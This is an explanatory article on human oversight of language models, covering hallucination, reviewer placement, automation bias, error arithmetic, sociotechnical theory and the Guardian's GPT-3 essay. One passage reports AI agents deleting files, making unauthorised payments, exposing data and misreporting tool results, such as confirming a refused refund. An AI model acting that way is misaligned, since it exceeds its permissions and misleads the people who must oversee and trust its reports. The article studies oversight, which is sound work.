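# Human Oversight of Language Models and How Far It Can Scale

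## What human oversight of a language model involves

Human oversight of a language model means that people with the authority to do so monitor the model, check and correct its output, and stop or override it when necessary. A language model is a program that writes text, including computer code, in response to written instructions. Shops, law firms, hospitals and newsrooms use these models, and they usually have a person check the output because some of it is wrong. People debate why humans should supervise a model at all, whether they are supervising only its text or the model together with the people and rules around it, which researchers call a sociotechnical system, and how much output they can supervise properly as the volume grows.

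A small example illustrates most of the ideas involved. Suppose an online shop uses a model to draft replies to customers. A customer asks for a refund because the kettle she bought five weeks ago no longer heats. The model drafts an apology that cites a 60-day refund period for any purchase and promises the money by Friday, but the shop's actual limit is 30 days.

### How a model writes, and why its mistakes read well

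A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, write this as P(x_t | x_{1:t−1}), the probability of token x_t given the tokens before it. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. After "we refund any purchase within", the numbers 14, 30 and 60 are all plausible and grammatical continuations. This procedure doesn't use the returns policy unless someone has put the policy into the model's instructions or given the model a way to fetch it.

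The 60-day promise is a hallucination, which is fluent output that has no support in the model's input, in any document it has retrieved, or in the world. A model may hedge a true statement and assert a false one flatly, so tone is a poor guide to accuracy. An employee at the shop could read the draft five times and find nothing wrong with it, so she has to check the returns policy to catch the error.

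Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave a statistical explanation. They asked an open model three times for the birthday of one of the researchers, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns the patterns of a very large body of text. Spelling has patterns to learn. A stranger's birthday has none. To make this precise, they turned writing into a yes-or-no test. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then proved that

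err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the model's error rate when it writes, err_iiv is its error rate on the yes-or-no test, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which is usually small after pretraining. Each correct birthday has 364 incorrect alternatives, so |V|/|E|, the ratio of valid to invalid statements, is small too, and a model that cannot tell right dates from wrong ones will write many wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

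A model can avoid the bound by answering "I don't know", which isn't an error, and later training could encourage that answer. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that abstains.

Chaturvedi and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates fall from one release to the next, but conclude that organisations have to manage the problem and cannot wait for it to disappear. The mathematics supports a somewhat weaker claim. It explains why errors arise on rare and arbitrary facts, but provides no error rate for a model that can read the shop's policy. Software can find some of the errors. One method draws ten answers to the same question and measures how far they disagree. If seven answers give 60 days, two give 30 and one gives 14, the program can send the case to a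 person. If all ten give 60 days, the method detects no error, even if 60 is wrong.

### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot returns text and waits for the next message. An agent is a language model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools, for example to run commands. In the shop, an agent might look up the kettle order, issue the refund, change the stock record and email the customer before any employee has read any of its output.

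The reviewer's job changes when a language model acts as an agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists agents that silently delete files, make unauthorised payments or expose private data. Checking the final text won't reveal most of this, so the reviewer has to follow the intermediate steps, which agents generate faster than a person can read. Agents also misreport the results of their tools. For example, an agent can email a customer to confirm a refund that the payment system refused.

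### Where the reviewer can stand

A person who must act on each output before it takes effect is *in the loop*. For example, each draft might wait in a queue until an employee sends it. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, guidance from Singapore's data protection regulator, gives the example of a doctor who uses a system to identify possible diagnoses but makes the final diagnosis.

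A person *on the loop* watches a system that runs by itself, and can intervene. In this version, the shop's replies go out after ten minutes unless a supervisor holds one back. The two arrangements can look nearly identical on a screen, but *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by the person's causal role. A person in the loop has to approve a reply before it is sent, while a person on the loop can stop a reply that would otherwise go out. If no reviewer is present, the first arrangement sends no replies and the second sends all of them.

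Other reviewers only audit replies after they have been sent. The shop's auditor reads a sample of last week's replies, finds the 60-day promise and has someone correct the model's instructions, but the kettle customer has already received her email. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes tutors who work this way, reading logs of students' conversations with an AI system and giving structured feedback on its answers. If the shop instead held its replies for a nightly review, the reviewer could still stop the bad one, so Baum and Laux would class her with the people who watch live, despite the delay.

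A manager can also set goals and limits before the system runs, such as a rule that no reply may promise a refund. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking in a self-driving car. The braking happens too fast for anyone to veto, but a person can adjust its sensitivity in advance. Such limits cover every reply without anyone reading it, but they guard only against mistakes the manager thought of.

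A manager in this position can be called *over the loop*, though usage varies. Baum and Laux class her as on the loop, in a mode they call "anticipatory". PDPC treats "over" and "on" as the same thing, and European Commission guidelines list a "human-in-command" approach alongside in the loop and on the loop. PDPC also describes systems with the human *out of the loop*, such as the one the ride-hailing company Grab uses to assign drivers to passengers. Grab makes more than 5,000 assignments a minute, too many for staff to review, and a poor assignment does little harm. The company continually reviews how the model performs, so by Baum and Laux's account people still have a corrective role, though not over any single trip.

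Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that the current default is to keep a human in the loop, approving outputs before they are used. Many expected a gradual move to humans on the loop, who monitor the system and intervene when needed. One, speaking about the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at first, then removed step by step as confidence in the system grew. This was not possible in a defence surveillance case, because national law requires a human to take responsibility for lethal decisions.

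Researchers disagree about whether a gate counts as oversight. Mitchell and colleagues use the word broadly, for any mechanism through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Baum and Laux reserve it for people outside the default process who are prepared to intervene and able to do so. In their terms, an employee who clicks "approve" on every draft without judging it is a gate but provides no oversight. They are surely right about that employee, but their definition is narrower than ordinary usage, in which someone who checks the policy before pressing send is overseeing the model. They also allow one person to both work in the default process and oversee it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *Humanwashing* that writers use "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe while leaving unclear what the human does. EU law requires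 that people oversee high-risk systems effectively, so a person's presence is not enough.

### What the reviewer can do

The employee reviewing the kettle draft has four options. She can approve it as it stands. She can change 60 to 30 and remove the promise about Friday, which is output editing: correcting a model's draft by hand before anyone uses it. She can reject the draft and either write her own reply or ask for another draft. If she has the authority, she can also stop the system from drafting replies about refunds until someone has found the fault.

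Editing a reply corrects only that reply. The next customer with a broken kettle may well get the same false promise, so the person who edits and the person who can stop the system need to talk to each other. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes this process in radiology as monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. A radiologist who finds an error in an AI-generated report changes that report, while a clinical lead who sees a pattern of errors suspends use of the tool for the patients affected. The options also depend on when the review happens. An auditor cannot edit a reply that has already been sent, and stopping an agent does not recover a refund it has already paid.

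Automation bias and approval fatigue both interfere with this oversight. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, the employee approves the 60 days even though she has the returns policy open in another window. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that follows many routine requests for approval. She reads the first twenty drafts closely and finds them fine, but by the two-hundredth she is approving them without reading. Fatigue builds up with volume, so a shorter queue would help with it, but might not reduce automation bias at all, since that can affect her on the first draft. Mitchell and colleagues add anchoring, in which people agree with a system more readily if they see its answer before forming their own.

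### Supervising a model and training one

"Human in the loop" has another meaning in machine learning. *How to Enable Effective Cooperation Between Humans and NLP Models* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase for people whose feedback improves a model, as opposed to people who accept, reject or modify a model's suggestions and keep the final decision. The best-known method of using such feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely.

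In the shop's case, raters working for the developer may have preferred warm, helpful replies months before the kettle broke. Their ratings shaped the draft's general style, but the raters had no way to stop this particular email. The employee can stop it, though doing so does not change the model.

The two activities still affect each other. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists training on such preferences as one explanation for hallucination. Review can in turn affect the model if a developer trains on reviewers' approvals. Huang and colleagues note that current methods generally assume human feedback is correct. A 60-day promise that a tired employee approved without careful checking would therefore enter the training data as a good answer. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this kind of feedback loop, in which training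 reinforces the effects of poor oversight.

### How much there is to review in late 2026

Much of what people now have to check is longer than a customer reply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon to track the difficulty of the work that models can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the time human experts take on tasks that an agent has an even chance of completing. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the experts are new to each project, as a freelance contractor would be.

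METR's latest results appeared in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models perform worse on tasks where no program can score the result. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, Newsroom America, 2026).

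OpenAI's internal figures are similarly uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and that they failed on 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). The 46% looks low beside a horizon of a week, probably in part because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR has itself found that agents do worse on messier work.

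Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a week's worth of code can arrive for review in a day or two. They also fail about half the time on tasks at their 50% horizon. METR found that an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A reviewer who knew in advance which tasks belonged to each group could divide her time accordingly, but she usually has to check the work to find out.

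## The model and its supervisor as one system

The sociotechnical view, which came out of research on coal mining about 75 years ago, holds that performance depends on how well people, machines, tasks and rules fit together. For example, two shops could use the same model to draft refund replies and send out very different numbers of false promises. One might give its reviewer the returns policy, time to check each draft against it and the authority to switch the model off, while the other gives its reviewer only a queue and a daily target.

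### Two ways to work a coal face

Britain's coal industry was mechanising in the late 1940s, when Eric Trist was a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, but productivity was not keeping pace with mechanisation. Miners were leaving for factory jobs, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%, as Trist recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). Before mechanisation, small groups of miners had carried out the whole cycle of getting coal and organised the work themselves. The mechanised "longwall" method put dozens of men along one coal face, each with a single task, and left the coordination to supervisors.

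Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to the Yorkshire colliery where he had worked and found that men on a new seam had formed largely self-governing groups that swapped roles and shifts. They had high output, few accidents and little absence. The regional coal board stopped the research and objected to any mention of the new seam in print, so Trist and Bamforth's 1951 article dealt with the conventional longwall instead. *Sociotechnical Systems*, a Talking About Organizations episode about the article, describes its subject as a technological change that tore apart the industry's social structure.

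Engineers of the time usually chose the technology and then built whatever organisation it seemed to require. Trist concluded this was a mistake, because both economic results and job satisfaction depend on the fit between the people and the equipment. If he was right, the same machinery could perform well or badly depending on how people arranged the work around it.

In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues tested this on two longwall faces at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and set of jobs. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, which the researchers called composite, 41 men worked as a single team, shared their pay equally and rotated between tasks and shifts.

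| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on work outside the main cycle | 32% | 0.5% at most |
| Shifts missed | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

How the men were paid explains much of the first row. Cuttermen on the conventional face were paid by the yard, so they lost nothing by leaving coal behind for the fillers to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton and cared little how their roof supports would hinder the men who moved the conveyor on the next shift. The men on that face spent about a quarter of their total time on extra work that other groups had made for them.

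The comparison covers only two faces. The coal was thicker on the composite face, so Trist and colleagues measured each face against its own potential. The 67% figure is also not adjusted for the conventional face's less efficient haulage. Trist and colleagues attributed some of that inefficiency to the organisation, since managers kept taking men off haulage maintenance to help faces that had fallen behind. Even so, the gap is hard to explain by machinery, which was nearly the same on both faces.

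### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what happens to human operators when a machine takes over most of the work, drawing mainly on industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. But designers make errors too, and they can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so operators are left with the rest. In practice, operators have to notice when the automatic system has gone wrong, and then either call for help or take over.

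An operator who has to take over from automation needs skills that it has stopped him from practising. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. After a long period of only watching, he may overshoot, and then he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own action. His knowledge fades as well, since people recall best what they use often. He also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. And he takes over only when something is already wrong, when he needs more skill than usual.

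She also noted some concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained from running plants manually. Later generations of operators would not have those skills.

Research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can monitor a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but someone then has to notice if it fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge's last argument is that the operator has "an impossible task" because the computer was installed to make better decisions than he did. He cannot check those decisions by making them again himself, so he can judge only whether they look acceptable.

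The part about skill applies fairly directly to language models. An employee who has not written a refund reply for a year will be slower to see what is wrong with one, and someone hired after the model arrived may never have learned to write one. The half-hour limit applies better to a supervisor on the loop than to a reviewer in the loop, who stays busy working through her queue. The impossible task arises only where checking is as hard as doing the work. An employee can use the returns policy to catch a false promise by a model that writes much better than she does, but a week's worth of code may come with no such document to check it against.

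As remedies, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also thought that automatic systems should fail obviously. If people have to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely intervene. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to her own profession. Human factors engineers tend to treat the variability of human performance as a liability, although few of their usual solutions would work if people didn't adapt.

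### The MABA-MABA trap

Lawmakers often respond to a worrying algorithm by requiring a human somewhere in the process. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) calls the reasoning behind this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At". The psychologist Paul Fitts drew up an early list for air traffic control in 1951, in which machines were better at repetitive, routine work and people were better at improvising. The trap is to assume that combining a rigid algorithm with a flexible person will produce a system that is both consistent and flexible.

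The three law professors accept that the lists contain some truth, but they object that combining a person with an algorithm changes what each of them does. A person can slow down a fast algorithm or, if biased, undo its consistency. The algorithm's speed can leave the person too little time to use the judgement she was included for. At worst, the hybrid has the weaknesses of both and some failures that neither would have alone.

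Their examples come from complex machinery. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an instrument indicated that an open valve was closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. Staff took actions that uncovered the core, which partly melted. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, without knowing that this removed safeguards and allowed one steering station to take control from another. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed.

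Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to decide what the person in a hybrid system is for, and then to regulate the system as a whole. The person might be there to correct errors, take responsibility, protect the dignity of those affected, or add friction that slows the process down. These roles call for different designs, since someone whose job is to slow down refunds, for example, could do it well without ever finding a mistake.

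### Set-ups as computations

Terms such as "in the loop" don't specify how much a person can change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to specify this mathematically, using oracle machines. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, pass a question to an outside source called an oracle, and continue with the answer. Here the program T stands for the AI and its workflow, the oracle f stands for the person's judgement, and T^f is the two working together. The person may also write an emergency stop symbol, which halts the program with no output.

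They call a question to the person a *real query* if the program can continue in more than one way after it and can end with more than one possible output. Stopping does not count as an output. They then sort set-ups by the number of real queries:

- In *trivial monitoring* there are none. The person can stop the program but cannot alter its result, so T by itself defines a total function, with one answer for every input.
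- In *endpoint action* there is exactly one, and the person's answer becomes the output. Computer scientists call this a many-one reduction.
- In *involved interaction* there are several, possibly with no limit set in advance. This is a Turing reduction.

Their example is a route planner. A driver who can only take or ignore a single suggested route is monitoring trivially. If the planner offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most economical, the driver's choice is an endpoint action. An involved planner might start with "I want to visit my sibling", ask when and with whom, and end up recommending the train.

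In the shop, an employee who can only send or hold the kettle reply is a trivial monitor. If she can rewrite the reply before it goes out, her oversight is an endpoint action. If she tells the model about the 30-day limit, reads a new draft and asks for further changes, the interaction is involved. This classification differs from the one based on the person's causal role, since an employee in the loop is still a trivial monitor if she can only approve or hold replies. "Trivial" is an unfortunate word, since holding back a false promise may be all the customer needs, though Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that a gatekeeper can be crucial for safety.

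A Turing reduction, which allows more involved interaction, can solve more problems than a many-one reduction with the same oracle (here, the same employee with the same abilities). But every real query adds branches to the computation, which makes it less predictable. The mathematics also leaves out human limits. A series of 20 yes-or-no questions is computationally equivalent to one menu with 2^20 (1,048,576) options, but nobody could use such a menu. The number of queries also doesn't guarantee that the employee's judgement matters. A system could ask her to add one and one, or ask for her opinion and then ignore it. An inspector can easily confirm that she is present, but will have much more trouble establishing what she contributes.

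For this reason they pair the three classes with five categories of failure: the AI itself, the process and workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside circumstances such as bad laws. They expect automation bias and fatigue to be a particular risk for trivial monitors. Endpoint actions rely heavily on a clear interface and enough time, because the outcome depends on one decision. In involved interaction, roles can become unclear, and many small exchanges can hide how little the person is changing the result.

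The 2019 Notre-Dame fire shows how an endpoint action can fail even when no AI is involved. The alarm system sent the monitoring office a short message that did not specify where the fire was. The employee on duty, who was on his third day and had no supervisor with him, phoned a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade.

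The 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian was a case of trivial monitoring. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, but Uber had not programmed it to classify jaywalkers, and it spent 4.1 seconds trying categories such as "bicycle". It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had had nothing to do for 19 minutes and was looking down, allegedly at a phone. A more attentive driver might have braked in time, but Uber had designed a job in which the driver's attention was very likely to lapse.

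### The arithmetic of residual error

Where the person's role is to correct errors, a short formula connects the model's performance to hers. Let e be the model's error rate, c the reviewer's catch rate, and s the share of correct outputs that she spoils, for example by changing a correct 30 days to 60. The residual error rate R is

R = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

Suppose the model drafts 1,000 replies and 50 are wrong. The reviewer catches 80% of the errors and introduces none, so 10 wrong replies go out. The shop then buys a better model that makes only 10 errors per 1,000. Errors are now so rare that the reviewer's attention drifts and she catches only 40% of them, so 6 wrong replies go out. Customers receive only 40% fewer wrong replies, even though the model makes 80% fewer errors.

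In this example, her inattention can't leave the shop worse off than before, because even if she caught nothing, only 10 errors would get through, the same number as under the old model. With a smaller improvement, the shop could end up worse off. If the new model made 30 errors and her catch rate still fell to 40%, 18 wrong replies would go out.

The second term of the formula matters more as models get better. Review reduces errors only if the reviewer fixes more replies than she spoils, which means ec must be greater than (1 − e)s. If she spoils 1% of correct drafts, then with the old model she fixes 40 replies and spoils 9.5 on average, so her review reduces errors. With the better model she fixes 4 and spoils 9.9, so the shop would send out fewer errors if she stopped editing.

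These figures are invented. Bainbridge held that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, which supports the direction of the figures, but she gives no number for the drop. The formula counts a wrong greeting and a wrong refund as equal, and assumes that every error the reviewer catches is properly fixed. Its terms can also affect one another. A better model's errors may be harder to spot, and c will fall if the number of drafts grows but the number of reviewers doesn't. If the developer trains the model on careless approvals, e may rise, which is the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues warn about.

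A shop can estimate c with seeded errors, which are known mistakes planted among the drafts. It should probably use them sparingly. Bainbridge considered artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, but advised against it because the operators would stop trusting the system.

### Measuring the pair

If the fit between person and model matters, testing each alone will not be enough to predict how they do together. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of this with language models. Participants used four models, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and one from AI21 Labs, for social dialogue, question answering, crosswords, summaries and metaphors. The researchers recorded 1,015 sessions step by step, including users' queries and edits, scored the results, and asked users about their experience.

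Lee and colleagues found that the model that scored worst alone sometimes did as well as the others, or better, when people used it. Those models are now far out of date, so their rankings are only of historical interest, but the study's design is less dated. It distinguishes the model from the system that people use, which also includes the interface and the software that turns a user's actions into prompts. Changing either of these can change the outcome even if the model stays the same.

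Two years later Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a much broader meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the pairs did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to lose on decisions, such as classifying deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing medical cases. They often gained when creating something, such as a summary, an image or an answer in a chat. Only about a tenth of the papers studied creation, so there is less evidence for those gains.

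Two of the experiments, which MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* describes, make an instructive comparison because the AI was equally accurate in both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The model's error rate, e in the formula, was 27% in both tasks. The people judging hotel reviews raised the error rate to 31%, so they must have introduced more errors than they corrected. The people classifying birds cut it to 10%. Malone attributes the difference to people who are better at a task probably also being better at knowing when to trust the AI. This is a problem for oversight, because organisations increasingly use models for work that the models do better than the reviewers.

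Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this view is too pessimistic. They re-analysed the same 370 results and found that people in the typical experiment worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and were never told which answers had been right. Only 10 of the 74 studies they counted included such feedback, so people in the others had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

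They measured the pair's advantage over the better party with Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. The estimate was −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, though neither was clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss (−0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.48 to −0.11), while explanations with feedback were associated with a probable gain (0.30, from −0.18 to 0.48). None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the shop could easily tell its reviewer which of last week's approvals led to complaints.

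Pairs also do better when person and machine judge separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either kind alone, because their different errors cancelled out. A reviewer who reads the model's draft first loses some of that independence.

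### Whether the system is too large to design

Critics often complain that sociotechnical theory includes everything. *Socio-Technical Theory* (Abbas and Michael, 2023) lists units of analysis from the individual and the organisation to the nation and society, and Trist counted media and buildings as socio-technical phenomena. A shop manager who learns that her refund replies depend on all of these things still does not know what to change.

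The complaint is weaker against the smallest of Trist's three levels, the primary work system, which is a bounded group of people with their equipment and a recognised purpose. For the refund replies, that system would be the model and its instructions, the returns policy, the queue, the reviewer and whoever can stop the model. The manager can change each of these and then measure R. Trist and his colleagues compared their two coal faces at this level. The comparison gives a manager grounds for choosing one whole arrangement over another, but it does not show which part helped most, because the composite face differed in pay, rotation and responsibility all at once.

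Drawing the boundary tightly can also hide problems that arise outside it. In the 1970s an American mine set up a self-governing section, which improved productivity and safety. An attempt to extend it to the rest of the mine failed, largely because miners outside the experiment resented the privileges of those inside it. Nobody could have found that problem by studying the section alone. A sensible practice is to begin with the primary work system and widen the boundary when something outside it is visibly affecting the results.

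### Whether the view excuses a bad model

If a failure is attributed to "the system", a developer can blame the way the model and its supervisor were combined, even when the product itself was defective. Chiodo and colleagues cite earlier work by Ben Green, who argued that policies requiring human oversight legitimise flawed government algorithms and shield their vendors from accountability, and by Madeleine Elish, who called the person who absorbs the blame a "moral crumple zone". Developers could also misuse Chiodo and colleagues' own conclusion that such failures usually come from poor integration. Uber's car, for example, could not recognise a person crossing the road in the wrong place, which was a defect regardless of how well Uber had integrated the driver.

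In the accidents that Crootof and colleagues describe, though, the people in charge first blamed the nearest person rather than the system. Boeing at first held the pilots responsible for two 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people. Investigators who looked further found a design flaw in the automated flight control, pilot training materials that omitted important information about it, and no effective way for the automated control to inform the crew. The US Navy charged the McCain's captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers. In both cases, the machine's defects came to light only through a study of the people and the machine together.

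The objection identifies a real weakness in how people might use the approach. A company that publishes only R can hide a poor model behind a diligent reviewer. With 50 errors in 1,000 drafts and a catch rate of 80%, the shop's customers see 10 wrong replies, and the supplier may never hear about the 40 that the reviewer caught. Reporting e, c and R separately would show the supplier how often its model is wrong and the shop how much it relies on one employee's attention.

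## The Guardian's GPT-3 essay and the early case for editing

On 8 September 2020 the Guardian published an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" It credited the piece to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced that summer. An editor had assembled the piece from eight of the model's outputs. Readers saw only the finished essay, so they could not tell how well the model wrote by itself.

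### Eight outputs, one essay

Amana Fontanella-Khan, the Guardian's US opinion editor, worked on the piece with Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley. According to Tobitt (2020), in *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece*, they asked GPT-3 for a 500-word op-ed in simple language on why humans have nothing to fear from AI, and supplied an introduction that included the line "Artificial Intelligence will not destroy humans. Believe me." Porr generated eight essays because the quality of GPT-3's output varied, and Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she found most thought-provoking. Within three days, people had shared the result more than 46,000 times.

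In a note at the end of the essay, the Guardian disclosed all this and said that editing GPT-3 was no different from editing a human writer. Dale (2021), in *GPT-3*, an industry column in *Natural Language Engineering*, found this "more than just a little disingenuous". Fontanella-Khan argued in defence that newspapers always edit what writers send them and publish the best arguments. But people had chosen this essay's topic, thesis and paragraph order, and part of its opening. Unlike a human columnist, GPT-3 also could not object to a cut or answer for what appeared under its name, so it seems most accurate to call the essay a joint product for which the Guardian was responsible.

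OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, from the GPT-3 period, similarly tells people not to present text written with AI as wholly human or wholly AI work. It also requires a human to take "ultimate responsibility" for the text. The Guardian's headline would have broken the first rule.

Fontanella-Khan also said the piece was representative of GPT-3's best outputs, which may be true but reveals little about a typical output. Dale cites an estimate by the writer Gwern Branwen that, for fiction, one GPT-3 sample in five was worth showing to others, compared with one in 100 for its predecessor GPT-2. At those rates, the chance that at least one of eight samples is good is 83% for GPT-3 (1 − 0.8^8) and 8% for GPT-2. Someone who sees only the best of eight GPT-3 samples will therefore usually see a good one, even though the model fails four times out of five. Splicing improves the odds further,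 because no single draft has to be good all the way through.

Charlie Beckett, who led a project on AI and journalism at the London School of Economics, thought the essay showed that such technology works best when journalists oversee it. He also wished the Guardian had released the raw outputs. Fontanella-Khan felt publishing all eight would have been too much, though the paper could have put them on a separate page. Without the raw outputs, the essay showed only what GPT-3 and a good editor could produce together.

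### OpenAI's early advice

OpenAI was recommending human review before the Guardian's essay appeared. In June 2020 it launched an API, an interface that lets other companies build GPT-3 into their products. In the launch post, updated that September, the first constraint listed as one that can make such products safer is "systems design that keeps a human in the loop" (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI also calls the products "sociotechnical systems" and says it works with developers to ensure that people monitor them for harmful behaviour.

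OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for developers, is more direct. It recommends "having a human review outputs before they are used in practice", especially for code and in high-stakes fields. A guide of that name existed by August 2021, when *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021) referred developers to it. The 2026 version keeps the recommendation and adds that reviewers should have whatever they need to verify the output. Someone checking a summary of notes, for example, should be able to open the notes.

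Review has also become a contractual duty for users. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in OpenAI's terms of use that requires users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review "as appropriate". The requirement is sensible, but it also benefits OpenAI by making customers responsible for catching the model's mistakes.

### Five arguments for supervision, then and now

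Dale's main argument was that GPT-3 was "untethered to the truth", so a user who didn't already know the answer could not tell whether GPT-3's answer was right. He concluded that if you can't trust some of its answers, you can't trust any of them. This argument is weaker now, because models can search the web, work from documents users supply and link to their sources. But users still have to open a source to check whether it supports the claim, and OpenAI's guide still warns of hallucination.

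Dale's conclusion was also too strong in 2020, since an editor doesn't need to trust an answer that she can check. He accepted this for writing tools, whose users can accept, reject or edit each suggestion. He was warier of uses where the reader can't judge the output, such as translating a contract from a language she doesn't know. He thought that even a lawyer who could correct a plain-English version of a legal text might learn to rely on it too much, and better models do not remove that risk.

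Bias was another common concern. insideHPC's *Why Humans Still Need to be Involved in Language-Based AI*, a November 2020 article by Christine Maroti of the translation company Unbabel, describes a test in which GPT-3's developers had the model complete phrases such as "She was very" many times. The model described women more often by their appearance, with words such as "gorgeous" and "petite", while its words for men were more varied. Developers have since trained models on human feedback to avoid the crudest cases, but OpenAI still lists bias among the limitations of its models. Editing is a poor remedy because an editor has no reason to object to a single description of a woman as "petite". The pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of outputs, so bias calls for audits more than for line editing.

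Maroti also argued that models miss context. If a friend answers "Do you like to cook?" with "I like to eat", people understand that the friend probably doesn't enjoy cooking. Current models handle such exchanges easily. They also handle the trick question Maroti quotes about how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, which GPT-3 answered with "two". Her argument still holds for facts that nobody has given the model. For example, a reporter may know that a source spoke off the record, but a model that has only the transcript will quote him.

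The argument from accountability has not weakened, because a model cannot lose its job, pay damages or apologise to someone it has misquoted, however well it writes. One newsroom leader told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that every journalist in the newsroom is responsible for every word they publish. Such a rule settles who answers for an error, but it doesn't make the error easier to find.

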